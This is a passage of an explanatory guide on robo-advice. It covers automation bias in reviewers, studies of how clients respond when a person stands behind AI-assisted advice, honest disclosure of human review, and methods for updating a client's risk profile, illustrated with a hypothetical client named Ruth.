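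Records of what reviewers opened also help show what they checked. A reviewer who approves 50 files without opening any credit records hasn't checked the clients' debts. Time spent is weaker evidence of checking. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers took an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or incorrectly.

If reviewers write down a view before they see the recommendation, the firm can also measure automation bias directly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, measures it as the share of AI-assisted assessments in which someone who was right alone switched to the AI's wrong answer. Suppose advisers judge 200 files, 20 of which contain planted faults. They identify 15 of the faulty files before they see the recommendations, but then change their minds and approve six of them. On the study's measure, automation bias occurred in only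 3 per cent of assessments, although the advisers abandoned 40 per cent of their correct judgements about faulty files. The five faulty files they never identified are a different problem, which better training or more information about the client is more likely to fix than a warning about trusting the software.

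## How clients respond when a person stands behind the advice

A reviewer can affect what a client does with a recommendation without changing it. Clients may follow advice more readily if they know an adviser worked on it, whether or not the adviser improved it.

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang and colleagues studied both the advice and the clients who received it at one of Germany's largest savings banks. The bank was exploring a product that would let customers invest in personal loans. Such loans can pay more than other fixed-income investments, but investors lose money if the borrower defaults.

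### What the bankers changed

The researchers trained an AI model on about 1.06 million past loans to predict defaults from seven facts, including the borrower's income, occupation and reason for borrowing. It was right about 73 per cent of the time on loans it hadn't seen. The researchers showed 27 experienced bankers ten loans each, from a set of 24. The bankers graded each loan's risk on a seven-step scale and recommended for or against investing. They then saw the AI's risk grade and gave a final answer. They never saw the AI's own recommendation, so they couldn't copy it. The researchers picked one first recommendation and one final recommendation from each banker at random, and paid €10 for each that was correct.

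Seeing the grade raised the bankers' agreement with the AI's recommendations from just under 60 per cent to 70 per cent. Their final recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a gap that could be due to chance. But the study had only 27 bankers, so it could have missed a modest loss of quality.

For the second stage, the researchers chose ten of the loans and used the bankers' most common final answer on each. The bankers had reversed the AI's recommendation on two, rejecting a €5,000 loan to a care worker and recommending a €30,000 loan to an engineer. Both borrowers repaid, so only the second reversal was an improvement. The AI and the bankers were each right on seven of the ten loans.

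### What the customers did

Research assistants recruited 137 customers at two branches in October and November 2021. The analysis covers 130 of them, because seven gave the same answer for every loan. For each loan, a customer could invest €100 or keep it. Customers decided on all ten loans, received advice and decided again. A lottery then paid some of them the result of one randomly chosen decision.

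The researchers told 45 randomly chosen customers that the advice came from an AI, 42 that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI, and 43 that it came from a banker. The third group received the same advice as the second, but nobody told them about the AI.

Customers in the "banker with AI" group followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often than those in the AI group, after adjustment for their first choices, their age and differences in the advice. On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, the unadjusted rates of following it were 79 per cent in the "banker with AI" group and 68 per cent in the AI group. The effect was 21.3 points on loans graded above moderate risk and 9.4 points on safer loans, though the smaller effect could be due to chance. There was no clear difference between the "banker" and "banker with AI" groups, so customers weren't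 responding to the idea of two advisers working together.

However, the descriptions differed in more than the source of the advice. The researchers told both groups with a banker that the banker had no financial reason to mislead them, but gave the AI group no such assurance.

### What the customers earned

Yang and colleagues report that payoffs after advice were about 45 per cent higher in the "banker with AI" group than in the AI group. This figure is easy to misread because it is based on the logarithm of each payoff plus one, which gives total losses heavy weight. On that scale, going from €0 to €100 adds 4.6, but going from €100 to €200 adds only 0.7. The reported gain of 0.371 could come from eight more loans in every 100 returning €100 instead of nothing, which would raise the average payoff by €8 per loan.

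The average payoff across all three groups was €115 per loan before the advice and €111 after it. A customer who followed every recommendation would have received about €107 per loan on the AI's advice and €111 on the bankers'. This is partly because both sets of advice steered people away not only from two loans that defaulted, but also from one at 18 per cent interest that would have more than doubled their money. The advice therefore reduced risk more than it raised earnings, and it did not increase income by 45 per cent. The lower risk may still be worthwhile for someone like Ruth, who can't afford a large loss.

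### Why a banker made a difference

In 2024 the researchers ran an online experiment with 100 German speakers and analysed the answers of 87. This time everyone received the same advice, with descriptions of similar length, and learned that it was right about 70 per cent of the time. Participants followed it 71 per cent of the time if they thought it came from a banker who had used an AI, and 65 per cent if they thought it came from an AI alone. After adjustment the gap was 7.1 points, less than half the gap in the branches. The gap again appeared mainly on the riskier loans.

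To explain the gap, the researchers point to emotional trust, meaning how comfortable people felt relying on the adviser. A banker's involvement raised this trust among participants who were unsure of their own decisions, and people with more emotional trust followed the advice more often. Expected accuracy didn't explain the gap. Before they learned who was advising them, participants guessed that a banker would be right 65 per cent of the time, an AI 69 per cent and a banker with an AI 76 per cent, but adjusting for these guesses barely changed the result.

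The evidence that emotional trust explains the gap is thin. The researchers tested five possible reasons, and only emotional trust passed the usual 5 per cent threshold. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result about 23 per cent of the time. Accounting for emotional trust also reduced the gap only from 7.1 to 5.9 points. The finding that people followed the banker more is better supported than the explanation for it.

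People don't always prefer a human source. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and found that they did not systematically favour those from humans. The results may differ because judging an answer is different from risking a loss.

### Vanguard's advisers and the clients who stayed

The German experiments measured decisions made in a single sitting. *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an adviser affects how long clients keep using automated advice, using data from Vanguard's hybrid service for 2014 to 2018. Software chose and managed the portfolios, while advisers explained the plans, stayed in touch and helped with matters such as tax and debt. The average client was 64 and had about $758,000 in the service, far more than Ruth.

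Vanguard matched new clients with advisers according to availability and workload, not skill or personality, which makes the comparison between advisers close to an experiment. The researchers scored each client's adviser by how many of the adviser's other clients had stayed, so the client's own departure couldn't affect the score. They then split the advisers at the median into high-retention and low-retention groups.

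This table shows the share of clients who quit each month, depending on their average return since joining.

| Client's average return | High-retention adviser | Low-retention adviser | Reduction in quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.33% | 0.44% | about 24% |
| Negative | 0.43% | 0.62% | about 31% |

An earlier version of the study, *Algorithm Aversion* by Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023), put the reduction at around 23 per cent in calm markets. The monthly differences are small but add up. After three years, 90.6 per cent of clients with high-retention advisers were still enrolled, compared with 86.8 per cent of other clients.

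The advisers had no significant effect on clients' portfolios or returns, so better investments can't explain why some advisers kept more of their clients. High-retention advisers spent 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 for low-retention advisers, and the extra time came from meetings the advisers arranged. In falling markets, low-retention advisers had more contact with their clients than high-retention advisers did, but apparently too late to reassure some of them.

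When explaining why they left, clients with low-retention advisers more often said that they wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the service's approach, while those with high-retention advisers more often mentioned cost and performance.

To interpret these results, the researchers built a model of a client who decides each month whether to stay. The client values the extra return she thinks the service earns, and also gets a monthly benefit that doesn't depend on returns, such as help with tax or peace of mind. She doesn't know the true extra return, so she revises her estimate after each month's result:

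new estimate = old estimate + (latest result − old estimate) ÷ (n + 1)

Here n is the client's confidence, measured in months of results. The more confident she is, the less a bad month changes her estimate. The model fits the data best if high-retention advisers give their clients initial confidence worth about 20 years of results, and low-retention advisers about 12 years. If the first month's return is three percentage points below expectations, a client of a high-retention adviser lowers her estimate by about 0.012 percentage points, and a client of a low-retention adviser by about 0.021.

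The monthly benefit is worth far more to a client than this confidence. In the model, moving from a low-retention to a high-retention adviser is worth as much to her as a one-off payment of 9.6 per cent of her wealth. The extra confidence alone would be worth 0.4 per cent, and the extra monthly benefit alone would be worth 8.9 per cent.

### Why staying isn't proof of good advice

The researchers inferred that benefit from the fact that clients stayed, without measuring it directly. A client who stays out of habit, or because a likeable adviser talks her out of leaving, looks the same in their model as one who is better off. The researchers also acknowledge that their data can't show whether advisers raised clients' confidence through useful information or persuasion.

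Staying with the service may well have helped many of these clients. On average, its portfolios earned about 0.2 percentage points a month more than those of Vanguard's self-directed investors and were probably better diversified, though people who choose advice may differ from those who don't. The study compares advisers only with one another, so it can't show how many clients would have left with no adviser at all. It is also inconsistent about whether the effect after poor returns is stronger for new or long-standing clients, so it doesn't identify which clients need an adviser most.

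Keeping a client can do harm when the advice is bad. Suppose a friendly adviser persuades Ruth to stay in her half-and-half portfolio for three more years without mentioning her credit card, and she pays $1,890 a year in interest, or $5,670 in total. If a less persuasive adviser had lost her after a month, she might have used the money to clear the card, but a retention score would rank that adviser lower.

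The firm also benefits from retention. The researchers estimate that a high-retention adviser brings in extra future fees worth about 0.26 per cent of a client's assets, or roughly $208 on Ruth's $80,000. Greig, one of the five researchers, worked at Vanguard.

Client satisfaction is a poor measure of the quality of advice for similar reasons. In a survey by Vanguard, which sells both automated and human advice, 88 per cent of robo-advised investors said they would be willing to switch to a human adviser. This shows that human advisers appeal to clients, but it doesn't measure how good their recommendations are.

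### Savers who keep the final say

Some services leave the decision to the client and have no human adviser. *Augmenting Investment Decisions with Robo-Advice* (Brière and Bianchi, 2022) studied employee savings plans in which a robo-adviser proposed investments and rebalancing but savers made the final decision. Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* summarises the findings. Subscribers logged in and traded more, and alerts made them more likely to rebalance. They also earned higher returns than non-users, and fully automatic rebalancing did only slightly better than letting subscribers decide.

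A well-timed alert can therefore prompt people to act on automated advice that has no adviser's name attached. Letting savers make the final decision also seems to do them little harm. But savers who rebalanced typically did what the robo-adviser suggested, so requiring their approval would probably stop few faulty trades.

The comparison with non-users needs some caution because savers chose whether to subscribe. Brière works at the asset manager Amundi, though Bianchi and Brière declare no material interest related to the research.

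### Sounding like an adviser

Software can also gain an adviser's authority by writing like one. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) tested style and source separately in an experiment with 285 American adults. They wrote advice for eight financial situations in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same for each situation. Some participants saw a source label that matched the style, some saw a wrong label and some saw none.

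Style had broader effects than the label, especially on how people rated the message and its safety. A label naming an expert mainly raised how knowledgeable they thought the source was. When participants ranked all three versions of new advice without labels, they liked the planner's style best. The researchers had written that version by hand, rewording the AI's advice to sound like a planner.

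The effects of style and label were largely additive, so an honest "AI" label on advice that sounds like a planner's probably won't cancel the effect of the style. But style, label and type of situation together explained at most about 15 per cent of the variation in ratings of quality, trust and willingness to follow the advice, and participants had no money at stake.

### When more reliance helps and when it harms

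Attaching an adviser's name to advice can make clients follow it more often without making it any better. Whether this helps them depends on how much of the advice is faulty.

Suppose a firm sends recommendations to 1,000 clients, and adding an adviser's name persuades 155 more of them to follow the advice, as the German branch result would suggest. Each client who follows sound advice gains $200, and each who follows faulty advice loses $3,000. If 5 per cent of recommendations are faulty, the 155 extra followers gain $6,200 in total. If 10 per cent are faulty, they lose $18,600. They break even when 6.25 per cent are faulty.

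A real review changes this result by removing faults. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that 10 per cent of recommendations are faulty before review, and that reviewers repair every fault they detect and never make sound advice faulty. They cover only the 155 extra clients who follow the advice.

| Detection rate | Advice still faulty | Total effect on extra followers |
|---|---|---|
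| 0 (name only) | 10% | −$18,600 |
| 0.15 | 8.5% | −$11,160 |
| 0.7 | 3% | +$16,120 |

The detection rates of 0.15 and 0.7 match the strict and generous readings of ASIC's 2017 audit results. At the lower rate, the review still helps clients who would have followed the advice anyway, since they receive fewer faulty recommendations, but it harms clients who would have ignored a faulty recommendation without the review.

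The example assumes that a person's name makes bad advice as persuasive as good advice. That is a reasonable fear if the name works mainly by making clients comfortable. Yang and colleagues warn that a person's involvement could lead clients to rely too much on poor advice. The danger is greatest for clients like Ruth, who might notice that nobody had asked about her credit card. If she thinks an adviser has already considered everything, she has less reason to mention it.

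Advisers can also introduce errors. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) compared portfolios recommended by human advisers and language models. The human advisers strongly projected their own portfolios onto clients, though older and more experienced advisers did so less. An adviser who keeps 80 per cent of their own money in shares might move Ruth further into shares and make her feel safer about it.

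### What a firm may fairly tell clients

A description of human review should be true of the client's own recommendation, not just of the firm. If staff read 300 of 100,000 recommendations after delivery, "our advisers review our advice" is accurate for only 0.3 per cent of them, but a client would naturally take it to mean that someone had read theirs.

| What happens | What the firm could tell the client |
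|---|---|
| Staff check a sample after delivery | "Software produced this recommendation. No adviser has read it. Our staff check about 3 in every 1,000 after clients receive them." |
| An adviser approves each recommendation | "Software drafted this recommendation. An adviser read it and your answers before we sent it and could have changed it. The adviser did not see your debts." |
| An adviser supports a portfolio that software manages | "Software chose your investments. Your adviser can explain them and help with tax and debt, but does not choose them." |

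The sentence about debts matters most to Ruth because it gives her a reason to speak up. The firm still has to ask about debts.

It is fair to tell clients that an adviser "could have changed" the advice only if the adviser had the time and authority to do so. A firm whose advisers approve 50 files an hour shouldn't say this. A firm also shouldn't advertise advice as "checked by an adviser" if tests with planted faults show that its reviewers catch only 15 per cent of the serious ones. The claim would be literally true, but clients would expect far more protection than they were getting.

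In the German study, the researchers told the "banker with AI" group that the banker, never the AI, made the final decision, which made clear who was in charge. They also told customers that one banker had given the advice, when it was the most common answer among several. The "banker" group never learned that an AI had contributed. The last two choices served the experiment, but a firm that did the same could mislead its clients.

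Statements about accuracy and pay need similar care. The researchers told customers that the AI had identified 70 per cent of borrowers who later defaulted, but not how often it wrongly flagged borrowers who repaid. The first figure means little without the second, because a system that flagged every borrower would identify 100 per cent of defaulters. The online experiment's statement that the advice was right in about 70 per cent of cases is easier to interpret. The assurance about the banker's pay was reasonable in the study, where accuracy determined the reward, but would be false at a firm that pays commission on sales.

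The firm's chatbot shouldn't write "I've reviewed your circumstances" under an adviser's name and photograph if no adviser has done so, because the statement would be false even with an "AI-generated" notice at the bottom of the page.

Before a firm describes its human review to clients, it can test the wording on volunteers with invented cases. It could show some of them a sound recommendation and others a faulty one, such as a fund purchase for someone with $9,000 of credit card debt, and vary how it describes the review. If "checked by an adviser" makes people more willing to accept the faulty recommendation, the firm should state the limits of the check more prominently and test again.

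## Updating a client's risk profile from answers and reactions

A client can also respond to a recommendation by changing the answers that produced it. Suppose Ruth has paid off her credit card and rebuilt her savings to $80,000. After a bad month for shares, she changes her questionnaire answer to say she is less willing to take risk than she was last year. The service may manage her money on an outdated profile for years if it ignores the change, but it will buy and sell whenever her mood changes if it acts on every new answer.

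### From an answer to a portfolio

A service with a portfolio optimiser turns her answers into a number for risk aversion. As Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, explain, most robo-advisers weigh a portfolio's expected return against its variance, a measure of how widely returns spread around their average. For a single period and a choice between shares and cash, the best mix is

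proportion in shares = expected excess return ÷ (risk aversion × variance)

The expected excess return is how much more shares should earn than cash. The variance is the square of the volatility, the standard deviation of yearly returns. If the volatility is 18 per cent, the variance is 0.18² = 0.0324. With an expected excess return of 5 per cent, a client with a risk aversion of 3 should hold 0.05 ÷ (3 × 0.0324) = 51 per cent in shares, and a client with a risk aversion of 5 should hold 31 per cent. For Ruth, moving from 3 to 5 means selling about $16,500 of shares.

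The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate a client's risk aversion from their portfolio. Someone who chooses to hold half their money in shares behaves like someone with a risk aversion of about 3.1. A firm can therefore learn from clients' choices as well as their answers, but only if the clients expect the same returns and volatility as the firm.

### Discounting a noisy answer

People often answer the same question about risk differently the second time. *Same Person, Different Advice* draws on two studies of this. In an American survey, 3,712 people answered a four-option question in 2007 and again in 2009, and 41 per cent changed their answer. In a Swiss and German study, 171 people rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, six months apart, and 36 per cent moved by at least two points. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two rounds of the American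 survey, so some of those people's attitudes to risk probably did change, but there was no crisis between the ratings in the other study.

A standard correction from the theory of testing moves the estimate only part of the way towards the new answer:

new estimate = prior value + reliability × (reported value − prior value)

Reliability is the proportion of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them. Researchers often estimate it by the correlation between two answers from the same people, which was 0.47 in the American survey and 0.57 in the other study. Suppose the question has a reliability of 0.6, the firm's prior value for Ruth is 3 and she now reports 5. The new estimate is 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.2, which gives her 37 per cent in shares instead of 31.

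This is the best estimate only if several assumptions hold. Ruth's answer must equal her true risk aversion plus a random error that is unrelated to how cautious she is. The prior value must be a fair estimate for someone like her, and the firm must have measured reliability on the same question and with similar clients. Her attitude must not have changed since the firm set the prior. If she has just lost her job and her true risk aversion is now 5, the correction discards 40 per cent of a real change.

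The discount should be larger if the firm sets its prior by predicting Ruth's attitude from facts such as her age and wealth, because those facts already account for some of the reliable differences between people. If ρ is the reliability and R² is the proportion of the variation in answers that the facts predict, the weight on the new answer is

(ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²)

With ρ at 0.6 and R² at 0.2, the weight is 0.5. Ruth's estimate becomes 4, and she gets 39 per cent in shares.

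A firm can also make the answer more reliable by asking several questions that measure the same attitude and averaging the responses. If each question has a reliability of 0.47, the average of three has a reliability of 0.73 under a standard formula.

### How often to ask

More frequent questionnaires seem an obvious way to keep a profile current. Capponi and colleagues show why they can make it worse. In their model, a client's risk aversion changes with age, the economy and personal events. The software can follow the first two, but it learns of personal events only when it asks. Her answer also depends on how the market has done since the firm last asked:

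reported value = true value × e^(−β × a)

Here a is the average monthly amount by which shares beat expectations over that time, and β is how strongly the client reacts. Suppose Ruth's true value is 3, β is 4, and shares do 10 percentage points worse than expected in one month. If the firm asks every month, she reports about 4.5 and gets 34 per cent in shares. If it asks once a year and the other 11 months go as expected, the average shortfall is less than one point a month, so she reports 3.1 and gets 50 per cent, close to the 51 per cent that suits her.

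To weigh this against the cost of an outdated profile, Capponi and colleagues measure how badly the portfolio fits the client. If γ is the risk aversion the software uses and γᶜ is the client's true value, their measure is the average, over all periods, of

|(1/γ − 1/γᶜ) ÷ (1/γᶜ)|

A result of zero means a perfect fit. If Ruth's true value is 3 and the software uses 4, the result is 0.25. Under the one-period formula, she then holds a quarter less in shares than she should, 39 per cent instead of 51.

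The researchers' example client has a 5 per cent chance each month of a personal event that typically raises or lowers risk aversion by a factor of nearly two. With β at 4 and share volatility at 20 per cent a year, their approximate formula gives these average errors.

| Months between questionnaires | Average error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 6 | 13% |
| 12 | 18% |

For this client, asking every four months is best, and asking once a year is about as bad as asking every month. The best interval is longer in volatile markets and for clients who react strongly to returns, and shorter for clients whose circumstances change often or by a lot. A firm should ask constantly if a client never reacts to the market, and should never ask again if nothing in her life changes.

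These figures come from assumed values of β and of the chance of a personal event, so a firm shouldn't copy the four-month figure. The model also assumes that a client asked once a year reacts to the average of the year. If Ruth's yearly questionnaire arrives the day after a crash, she may well react to the crash instead, and the service would keep her frightened answer for 12 months. Capponi and colleagues expect the bias to be worse when market events trigger the contact, which is also when clients are most likely to log in and change something.

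Liang, Strub and Wang (2023), in *Predictable Forward Performance Processes*, assume instead that clients answer accurately but have limited time to do so. Their software asks for new answers only when the worst plausible gap between the client's portfolio and the ideal one exceeds a limit the client has set. It should ask more often when her preferences or the market outlook are uncertain. Like Capponi and colleagues, they conclude that it should ask less often in volatile markets, but for a different reason. Both the actual and the ideal portfolio hold fewer shares when volatility is high, so the gap between them is smaller.

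That shared conclusion is risky in practice, because a volatile market may coincide with a recession in which clients lose their jobs. Both models reduce the client to a single number for risk aversion, but a firm can ask about facts and feelings separately. Market sentiment has little effect on the answers to a short monthly question about jobs, debts and when the client needs the money. The firm can ask about willingness to take risk on a fixed date, and postpone those questions if shares have just moved sharply.

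The *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, cover robo-advice and treat collecting client information as part of assessing suitability. The guidelines require firms to update that information regularly, according to CMS Law-Now's *ESMA guidelines on suitability updated to take into account sustainability factors* (2022). Some firms limit how often clients can change their risk profiles. Capponi and colleagues quote the American robo-adviser Wealthfront, which allowed one change of risk score a month and encouraged anyone who tried to make more than three changes in a year to find another manager.

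### When a client wants to sell after a fall

Suppose shares fall by 30 per cent and a client asks the service to move everything into cash. Researchers disagree about how far the software should follow that request.

Investors tend to become more cautious in recessions, when shares have historically offered a better return for their risk. Capponi and colleagues argue for resisting this caution. They simulated ten years of investing for a client who holds 60 per cent in shares while the economy grows, and compared three policies for recessions.

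| Held in shares during recessions | Average ten-year gain | Loss in the worst 1 in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 74% | at least 12% |
| 60% | 88% | at least 12% |
| 78% | 104% | at least 13% |

On $80,000, the client who cut back ended with about $11,000 less on average than the client who held steady, and had almost no protection against the worst outcomes. The researchers suggest encouraging clients to keep a fixed mix and showing them figures like these. They don't recommend buying more shares in a recession, because it is hard to tell when one has begun and clients are quick to blame software that seems to have made a mistake.

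The simulation assumes that shares earn an average of 13.7 per cent a year in recessions and 8.1 per cent otherwise, and that the client can wait ten years. Both assumptions may be false for Ruth. The model also treats the extra caution people feel in a recession as part of their true risk aversion, and counts only their reaction to recent returns as bias. By that definition, a service that resists a client in a recession may be overriding what she really wants, and higher average returns don't settle whether it should.

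Evidence from real accounts partly supports both sides. In *When Do Investors Freak Out?* (2021), Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues studied 653,455 American brokerage accounts. They counted a panic sale when an account's shares fell by 90 per cent in a month and trades caused at least half of the fall. They found that selling protected investors during a crisis, but many waited too long to buy back and missed the recovery. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Don't Panic Over Panic Selling* (2021), 58 per cent of panic sellers returned within half a year, but about 31 per cent never did. A client who wants to sell may therefore benefit more from setting a date to decide whether to buy back than from being told to stay invested.

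A firm might want to predict which clients will panic so it can step in early. The researchers' neural network correctly identified 69.5 per cent of the people who panicked in the following month and 81.5 per cent of those who didn't. But only about 0.1 per cent of investors are panic selling at any time. Among 100,000 clients, the network would therefore flag about 70 of the 100 who were going to panic, along with roughly 18,500 who weren't. A flag might justify a calm message about market falls, but it wouldn't give the firm a good reason to restrict anyone's account.

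A sale alone also doesn't show why a client sold. *Inside the Mind of a Stock Market Crash* (2020) matched surveys of Vanguard clients with their trades in February and March 2020. Immediately after the crash, clients who had been more optimistic about share returns sold more, while those who had been pessimistic left their portfolios largely unchanged. The trades were consistent with changes in clients' expectations for the market.

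The one-period formula can't separate a change in risk aversion from a change in expected returns. If Ruth cuts her shares from 51 to 31 per cent of her portfolio, her risk aversion may have risen from 3 to 5, or it may still be 3 and she now expects shares to beat cash by 3 per cent instead of 5. Software that records the cut as higher risk aversion will keep her at 31 per cent long after her optimism has returned. Asking her what she expects from the market would help to show which has changed.

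### Learning from scores

*PreFER* (Wang and Wong, 2026) proposes a way to learn a client's risk aversion without asking her to state it as a number. The software describes an investment, and the client scores how well it fits her before its outcome is known. The method has four steps, which the figures below illustrate with the one-period formula.

1. **Recommend.** The software starts with a guess, such as a risk aversion of 3, and recommends 51 per cent in shares. It tells Ruth that she would have about a 1 in 20 chance of losing more than $10,000 in a year.
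2. **Receive a score.** Ruth gives it 70 out of 100 and says it is too bold.
3. **Infer.** In the method, the score is highest when the guess is right and falls steadily as the guess moves away in either direction. A score of 70 could therefore come from a client who is more cautious than the guess or one who is less cautious. "Too bold" rules out the second possibility, so suppose the software concludes that her value is 4.
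4. **Recommend again.** It now recommends 39 per cent in shares, with a 1 in 20 chance of losing more than about $7,600. The steps repeat until her score passes a threshold.

One round would be enough if Ruth's scores were exact, but Wang and Wong assume that they contain errors and compare two ways of updating the estimate. The software can use only the value implied by the latest score, or average the values implied by all the scores. In one simulated example, the client's score for the recommendation based on the latest value fell from 99 to 43 per cent in a single step, after a shock made the client's feedback less consistent. With averaging, the same client's scores rose from 91 to 98 per cent.

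Wang and Wong prove that the averaged recommendation converges on the right one, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ √N after N interactions. Four times as much feedback therefore halves the error. They also show that the chance of the client accepting the Nth recommendation is at least

1 − σ² ÷ (N − 1) × (1/a² + 1/b²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and a and b are the distances from her true risk aversion to the lowest and highest values she would accept. If σ, a and b are all 0.5, the formula guarantees a 90 per cent chance after 20 scores. Most clients would not give that many scores, but the guarantee is very conservative. If the errors follow a bell curve, four scores give about a 95 per cent chance.

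The proof requires strong conditions. The client's risk aversion and the market outlook the software shows her must stay fixed while the software learns how risk-averse she is. She must be someone who would keep the same dollar amount in shares however rich she became. The errors in her scores must be independent of one another and average zero.

The last condition is the most likely to fail when it matters most. If Ruth scores five recommendations during a market fall, she may call all of them too bold. If her true value is 3 and the fall adds 1 to each implied value, the average will settle at 4, and more scores will narrow the software's margin of error around the wrong number. A firm that uses this method should spread the scores over different market conditions, or correct for recent returns, in line with Capponi and colleagues' model.

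Wang and Wong tested PreFER only in simulations, so nobody knows whether real clients' scores behave as the method requires. A high score also shows only that a client likes the described gains and losses, and she could give full marks to a portfolio whose losses she can't afford.

*Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) describes a robo-adviser that stores every answer from a client's past visits, keeps the set of preferences consistent with those answers, and uses one of them to choose a portfolio. If such a system treats each answer as exact, one careless reply could exclude the client's real preferences, so it needs a way to withdraw an answer.

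### How language models treat a changed answer

*Same Person, Different Advice*, published in October 2026, measured how strongly language models respond to a changed answer. The researchers described 800 households from the American survey to seven models from five companies, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They described each household twice, once with its 2007 answer about risk and once with its 2009 answer, and kept every other fact the same.

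The recommended proportion in shares changed by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Among households whose answer changed, it changed by 24 to 35 points. Repeating the same description changed it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so most of the change came from the answer. For Ruth, a change of 30 points would mean buying or selling $24,000 of shares because she chose a different option on a form.

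The instability was worst for younger people. Averaged across the models, the recommendation changed by about 20 points for households under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models reacted more strongly when they did.

A recommendation should change somewhat when a client gives a new answer, because the answer carries information. The researchers used the reliability correction to work out how much. The answers had a reliability of 0.47 and the other facts predicted 21 per cent of their variation, so a new answer should get a weight of (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) = 0.33. To find out how each model would treat a perfectly reliable answer, the researchers told it that people almost always repeat their answers. Five models responded to the answer about as strongly without this note as with it. Without the note, the two Claude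 models responded 77 and 89 per cent as strongly as with it. Overall, the recommendations changed 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as they should have under the correction.

That comparison depends on how reliable the answers were, and they were more reliable than 0.47 suggests if some of the changes between 2007 and 2009 were real. With a reliability of 0.8, which is higher than the researchers have seen for any single question, six of the models still overreacted by 30 to 50 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 was roughly in line. The study doesn't show that people lost money or that human advisers do better.

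The researchers tried warning the models that about four in ten people change their answer after a couple of years. This steadied most of the models, but it also moved clients towards a middling portfolio. People who had said they weren't willing to take any financial risk now got 22 per cent in shares on average, up from 4 per cent. If their caution was real, the warning made the advice worse. A firm that wants to give answers less weight should do so in ordinary code before the model sees them, so that staff can check the arithmetic and explain it to the client.

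Asking the client worked much better. In a further test with 200 of the households, the models saw the previous answer and a new one that differed by one level. A scripted client then said either that the new answer was a mistake or that the change was deliberate. The second column of this table shows how far a mistaken answer moved the recommendation, and the third shows how strongly the models responded to a deliberate change, compared with advising at once.

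| Method | Change after a mistaken answer | Response to a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| Advise at once | 33.5 points | 100% |
| Warn the model that answers are noisy | 17.8 points | 52% |
| Ask the client one question | 1.9 points | 112% |

Real clients will be less clear than a script, and some won't know why they chose a different answer. Even so, the test shows the advantage of asking, because a question can separate real changes from mistakes, while discounting gives both less weight.

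### When a changed answer should take effect

A firm could combine these findings in a simple policy for the weeks between full reviews.

| What changed | What the service does |
|---|---|
| A fact, such as a lost job or an earlier retirement date | Confirms it and updates the profile at once |
| Willingness to take risk, by too little to move the portfolio five points | Records the answer and keeps the portfolio |
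| Willingness to take risk, by more than that | Asks the client why before changing anything |
| Willingness rises while ability to bear a loss falls, or the client wants to sell everything | Passes the case to an adviser |

The question should be neutral, such as "Last year you chose a different answer. Was one of them a mistake, or has something changed?" If Ruth says she clicked the wrong option, the service restores the old answer. If she says the change was deliberate, the service shows her that she would sell about $16,500 of shares, give up about $820 a year in expected return, and reduce her 1-in-20 loss from about $10,000 to $6,000. If she still wants the change, the service should apply it in full, without the reliability discount. How much risk she is willing to take is her decision, and the discount is for answers the firm has no chance to ask about.

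To help tell a change of circumstances from a mood, a firm can check whether the client can name an event, such as a divorce, an illness or a new child, and whether other clients are changing too. If 2 per cent of clients become more cautious in a normal week and 10 per cent do so in the week after a market fall, about four in five of the changes in that second week would probably not have happened without the fall. The firm still has to ask each client who became more cautious, because these figures don't show which of them changed because of the fall.

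The service can also ask again later. If Ruth gives the same answer two weeks apart and the errors are independent, the average of the two has a reliability of 0.75 instead of 0.6. Her estimate rises from 4.2 to 4.5, which gives her 34 per cent in shares. If the market is still falling, the second answer may reflect the same fear as the first and so add less information. And if shares fall another 10 per cent while the firm waits, the $16,500 that Ruth wanted to sell loses $1,650. The firm should therefore ask its first question immediately and suggest answering again later only to clients who are unsure.

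Some cases need an adviser whatever the client answers. For example, a client who changes her risk score for the third time in a year may not understand the question, or may have a worry that the questionnaire doesn't cover. As with other referrals, the firm can set the threshold by weighing the cost of a review against the likely harm.

The service also has to detect when an answer should have changed but didn't. After Ruth loses her job, she may still rate her willingness to take risk at 8 out of 10, so her risk answers wouldn't reveal the change. But if her monthly payments into the account stop, the software can ask whether her income has changed. It shouldn't alter her portfolio on that evidence alone, because she may just have switched banks. If she confirms that she has lost her job, the firm should work out how much she needs for the coming months and move that money out of shares,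 even if prices have just fallen. Otherwise she may have to sell at a worse price to pay her rent.

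## What client ratings can and cannot show

A firm learns about a client from a changed answer. To learn about the service, firms also ask clients for a thumbs-up, a score out of five or a short comment. These ratings have a different purpose from the scores in PreFER, which help the software estimate one client's risk aversion. Managers use ratings to compare versions of a service, and developers sometimes train language models on them.

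Suppose Ruth gives five stars to the original service, which never asked about debt. She can tell that the questions were easy to follow, the messages were polite and the summary page had her age and salary right. But to judge whether the portfolio suited her, she would have to know what the questionnaire left out, what a competent adviser would have recommended and how much she could lose in a bad year.

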